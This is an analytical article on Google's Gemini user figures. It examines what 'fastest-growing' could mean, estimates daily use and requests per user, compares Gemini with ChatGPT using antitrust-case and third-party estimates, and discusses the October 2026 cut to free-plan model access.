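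High percentage growth is easier to achieve from a small base. A product that goes from 1,000 users to 100,000 has grown by 9,900%, far more than Gemini has in any published interval, and Google has surely had many launches like that. In October 2026 Alphabet again called Gemini its fastest-growing product, although Rijo calculated that the app had grown only 5% since July.

It is fairer to compare how long products take to grow between the same two sizes. Google reported about 900 million users for both Gmail and Gemini at I/O in May, 11 years apart. It announced a billion users eight months later for Gmail and 12 weeks later for Gemini. Both times are approximate because the user counts are rounded, but the difference is large enough that Gemini almost certainly grew faster at that size.

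The same method puts AI Mode ahead of Gemini. Gemini took about 22 months to grow from 90 million users to a billion, while AI Mode went from its first experiment to a billion in at most 14. AI Mode's usage also rose faster. Mohan reported that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, a rate that multiplies the total by more than eight in three quarters and more than 16 in four. Daily requests in the Gemini app rose a little over sevenfold in the year to May 2026, according to Pichai.

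### When the claim is true

| Meaning of "fastest growing" | Among the products on Neowin's list | If AI Mode also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Least time from launch to a billion users | Probably true, but Lens and Discover are uncertain | False |
| Most users gained in a year | Plausible but unproven | False |
| Highest percentage growth from any starting size | Almost certainly false | False |
| Highest percentage growth between the same two sizes | True against Gmail, unknown for most others | False |

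Pichai's claim is easiest to defend if it means that Gemini reached a billion users sooner after launch than Google's other products did, and if AI Mode is counted as part of Search. Google could settle most of the remaining doubt by publishing the launch date and the billion-user date for each of the 14 products.

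## How often people use the app, and how it compares with ChatGPT

A billion monthly users could include many people who opened the Gemini app only once. Daily figures are a better guide to regular use, but only two are public, both from the slide from the 2025 antitrust hearings. According to Schoon, the slide showed 9 million daily users in October 2024 and 35 million in March 2025.

The *daily-to-monthly ratio*, which is daily users divided by monthly users, is a rough measure of how regularly people use a product. Gemini's monthly users nearly quadrupled that winter, from 90 million to 350 million, while its daily users grew from 9 million to 35 million. The ratio was 10% both times, so the average user came back no more often.

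A ratio of 10% means that the average monthly user opened the app on three days in a 30-day month. Suppose 100 people use it during the month, and 10 of them use it on a typical day. Over 30 days that makes 300 days of use, or three per person. Very different habits can produce roughly the same average. All 100 people could have used the app on three days each, or seven could have used it every day while the other 93 opened it only once.

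### Daily users tripled in a year

Google does not appear to have published a daily count since then, but in July 2026 Pichai told investors that daily active users had tripled in a year. Monthly users grew by a factor of 2.1 in that time, from 450 million to 950 million, so the ratio of daily to monthly users must have risen by about 42%.

If 10% of monthly users still used the app on a given day in July 2025, it had 45 million daily users then and 135 million a year later, which is 14% of its 950 million monthly users. The average monthly user would have gone from using the app three days a month to a little over four. The 10% is an assumption, so the table also shows results for other starting percentages.

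| Ratio in July 2025 (assumed) | Daily users, July 2025 | Daily users, July 2026 | Ratio in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 million | 108 million | 11% |
| 10% | 45 million | 135 million | 14% |
| 12% | 54 million | 162 million | 17% |
| 19% | 86 million | 257 million | 27% |

The 10% row seems the most likely, because the ratio did not change between October 2024 and March 2025. Because Google rounds its monthly figures, the 2026 ratio in that row could be anywhere from 13.5% to 16%.

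Google was moving Android owners from Google Assistant to Gemini that year, which could have raised the ratio even if people didn't come to like Gemini more. Someone who set a timer by voice every evening would become a daily Gemini user without changing their habits.

### Requests grew faster than users

At I/O in May 2026, Pichai said daily requests in the app had grown more than sevenfold in a year. Monthly users had grown from 400 million to 900 million, a factor of 2.25, so daily requests per monthly user roughly tripled.

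The actual number can be estimated from the antitrust case. Google put the Gemini app's daily queries at roughly 140 million on 28 March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). If queries grew as fast as users over the next two months, there were about 160 million a day by I/O in 2025, and a sevenfold increase from there would bring the total to 1.1 billion a day. The average monthly user would have gone from making 12 requests a month to about 37.

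This assumes that a "query" in court and a "request" on stage are the same thing, which Google has not confirmed. But other evidence also suggests that use grew enormously. In August 2026, Google reported 150 million images a day, which is more than all the queries the app received on that day in March 2025.

Daily users tripled while requests grew sevenfold, so each daily user must have been making a little over twice as many requests, perhaps nine a day instead of four. (The two growth figures cover slightly different years, one ending in July and the other in May.) Some of the increase probably came from tasks that take several requests, such as editing a picture in steps.

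### ChatGPT on the same measures

Google also estimated ChatGPT's use for the 2025 hearings, so March 2025 is the best month for a direct comparison. It estimated that ChatGPT had 160 million daily and 600 million monthly users, as TipRanks reported, and the court's findings list 1.2 billion queries a day. The ratios in the table are calculated from those numbers.

| March 2025, by Google's figures | Gemini | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's lead |
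|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 350 million | 600 million | 1.7 times |
| Daily users | 35 million | 160 million | 4.6 times |
| Daily-to-monthly ratio | 10% | 27% | 2.7 times |
| Queries a day | 140 million | 1.2 billion | 8.6 times |
| Queries per daily user | 4 | 7.5 | 1.9 times |

Gemini had more than half as many monthly users as ChatGPT, but the average ChatGPT user opened the app on eight days a month, compared with three for Gemini, and asked more questions each time. Together, these differences meant that ChatGPT received almost nine times as many questions.

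The ChatGPT column warrants some caution because Google was estimating a competitor's use while arguing in court that it faced strong competition. Whitwam (2025), in *Google reveals sky-high Gemini usage numbers in antitrust case*, placed some trust in Google's own figures because its past conduct had already hurt it in the case. That reasoning supports the Gemini column more than the ChatGPT one, since Google could have misjudged ChatGPT's use without intending to mislead. OpenAI was then claiming more than 400 million weekly users, which at least falls between Google's daily and monthly estimates for ChatGPT, as a weekly figure should.

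Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Instagram, had nearly 500 million monthly users in September 2024, according to Schoon. Google estimated that it received a little over 200 million queries a day the following March. That is about 0.4 queries a day per monthly user, the same as Gemini, compared with two for ChatGPT, though the Meta ratio is rough because its two figures are six months apart. Light use is what one would expect of assistants that many people come across in a product they already have.

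Gemini has since narrowed the gap. But if its ratio of daily to monthly users was 14% in July 2026, its 135 million daily users were still fewer than ChatGPT had in March 2025, when ChatGPT had far fewer monthly users than Gemini's 950 million. The estimate of 1.1 billion requests a day in May 2026 is also just below ChatGPT's level 14 months earlier. If Gemini's ratio in July 2025 was somewhat higher than assumed here, it would match ChatGPT's March 2025 figure for daily users. But to match ChatGPT's ratio of 27%, Gemini's ratio would have had to reach 19% by July 2025, nearly doubling in four months, and nothing suggests that it did.

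ChatGPT's users have probably become more active too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. The study took a 0.1% sample of accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and followed them to the end of May 2026, so the six-month result covers only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks. It also isn't comparable with the tripling of Gemini's requests per user, because OpenAI followed the same accounts over time, while Google's totals compare everyone who used Gemini in 2025 with everyone who used it in 2026.

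### Which reached a billion first

ChatGPT almost certainly had a billion monthly users before Gemini did. Reuters (2026) reported that Sensor Tower estimated ChatGPT passed that number in May 2026, about three months before Google's announcement. The Next Web's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it* noted that this was an outside estimate and covered only app users. Including people who used only the website would mean ChatGPT reached a billion even earlier.

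Sensor Tower credited ChatGPT with reaching one billion monthly users in roughly three years, the fastest of any app. It seems to have counted from the launch of the phone app, because the chatbot opened earlier, in November 2022. Counting from that date, ChatGPT took about 42 months, almost the same as the 41 months Gemini took from the opening of Bard.

OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that its models "now reach more than one billion active users", according to CTV News. It did not say what period the figure covered, as Hürriyet Daily News also pointed out. The figure was probably weekly. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) described ChatGPT as on the verge of a billion weekly users, based on internal figures reported by The Information.

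Two months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese version of its developer conference recap, referred to 1.2 billion users in total. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported that these were weekly active users of ChatGPT.

If all these figures are weekly, OpenAI's growth sped up. It had 900 million weekly users in late February, gained about 100 million over the next five months, and gained about 200 million in the two months after that. The start of the school year may have helped, or the September total may include users of more products.

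### Why weekly and monthly counts don't compare

In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini had one billion monthly users. The 20% difference understates ChatGPT's lead, because a monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one.

How far a weekly user count falls below a monthly one depends on how often each person uses the app. In July 2026, Gemini's average user opened the app on an estimated four days or slightly more. If everyone spread those days evenly, about one a week, nearly all of the 950 million monthly users would also appear in a weekly count. If about 107 million people used Gemini every day and everyone else used it once a month, the weekly count would be only about 300 million. Both cases fit the same daily and monthly totals, so a weekly figure cannot be calculated from the ones Google has published.

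Anyone who used ChatGPT in a given week also used it in the month containing that week, so 1.2 billion weekly users means at least 1.2 billion monthly users. Gemini would have needed to gain about 200 million users between August and October to match that minimum, but at its early summer pace it would have gained about 60 million.

ChatGPT's monthly total is probably higher than the minimum of 1.2 billion. In March 2025, it had about two weekly users for every three monthly users, if OpenAI's weekly figure and Google's monthly estimate were both right. At that ratio, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 1.8 billion monthly users. The monthly total would be lower if people now use ChatGPT more regularly, so a reasonable guess is between 1.2 and 1.8 billion.

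Weekly figures can also mislead because, as Whitwam noted, a company can choose which seven days of a month to report. A week in term time may look much better than one in the holidays. OpenAI's adoption study avoids this by always counting adults who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month. OpenAI may not use the same rule for its headline totals, but Google has not published any such rule for Gemini.

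### Estimates from outside the two companies

In September 2026, the measurement firm Comscore reported that Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants had risen from 17% in January to 30% in June, according to Rijo. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, while the combined share of the other five rose from 13% to 20%.

ChatGPT's share could have fallen even if people used it as much as before. If Americans sent 40% more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT's 50% share in June would be the same number of prompts as its 70% share in January. Gemini's prompts would then have grown about two and a half times in five months. Google's own requests grew sevenfold in a year, or about 2.3 times in five months if growth was steady. The two growth figures are fairly close, but one covers the United States and the other the world, and nobody knows whether ChatGPT's volume really stayed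 flat.

Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked or the margins of error, Rijo reported. A gain of 13 percentage points is probably too large to be noise in a good panel, but a change in who belongs to the panel could also produce a gain that size. Prompt shares also give heavy users more weight than a count of people does, because one person who sends 60 prompts counts as much as 60 people who send one each.

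OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market, Gemini 7% and Anthropic's Claude 3%. The estimate came out during the antitrust case. OpenAI may have been measuring something other than prompts, so the drop from 85% to Comscore's 70% may be partly due to a difference in method. Sensor Tower also found that ChatGPT was losing market share, with less than 50% of the AI assistant market in the first half of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

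The traffic figures OpenAI published earlier in 2026 are much more favourable to ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app, which it did not name. It also claimed that people spent four times as much total time on ChatGPT as on the next largest app, and four times as much as on "all others combined". Both claims about time can be true only if "all others" excludes the next largest app, or if the remaining apps had almost no use.

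Even if the next largest app was Gemini, the sixfold lead is hard to compare with Comscore's figures, because a visit can contain one prompt or thirty. Counts of mobile sessions may also leave out people who open Gemini with an Android phone's power button, since they never open the separate app. OpenAI's comparison could therefore be correct for apps and websites but still understate how much people use Gemini.

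Many people use more than one assistant, which makes market share harder to interpret. Sensor Tower found that Americans who used ChatGPT and then installed Claude in early 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, Reuters reported. If people treat Gemini the same way, most of its new users may still be using ChatGPT. Researchers could check this by surveying a representative sample of people about which assistants they used the day before, which would count people rather than accounts and show how many use both.

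### Paying users and the cut to the free plan

Google doesn't publish the number of people who pay for Gemini or the app's revenue. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers when it had just over 900 million weekly users, equal to between 5% and 6% of that number. That percentage is little help in estimating Google's, because Google's paid plans also include online storage.

Whitwam observed that every person using Gemini or ChatGPT costs the company behind it money, because running the models takes so much computing power. At the time of the 2025 hearings, Gemini didn't show ads with its answers, and Rijo found no mention of advertising in the app in Alphabet's October 2026 results. OpenAI, by contrast, had started an advertising pilot that reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million within six weeks. If Gemini's requests grew from about 160 million a day to more than a billion,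 Google had a strong reason to make each free answer cheaper.

On 9 October 2026, Google removed free accounts' access to the Flash and Pro models, leaving them only Flash-Lite, according to Rijo. Four days later, it released Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only on its paid Pro and Ultra plans. Google gave no reason on its help pages for cutting free access. Saving computing power is the obvious explanation, though Google may also have wanted more people to subscribe.

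The monthly count would be slow to show whether free users disliked the change. Alphabet published its "1B+" figure 19 days after the change, and anyone who used the app in the first week of October could still have been counted for that month, even if they later stopped. In later months, the count would still miss people who kept using Gemini but did so less often. A daily count would show a drop in use almost immediately.
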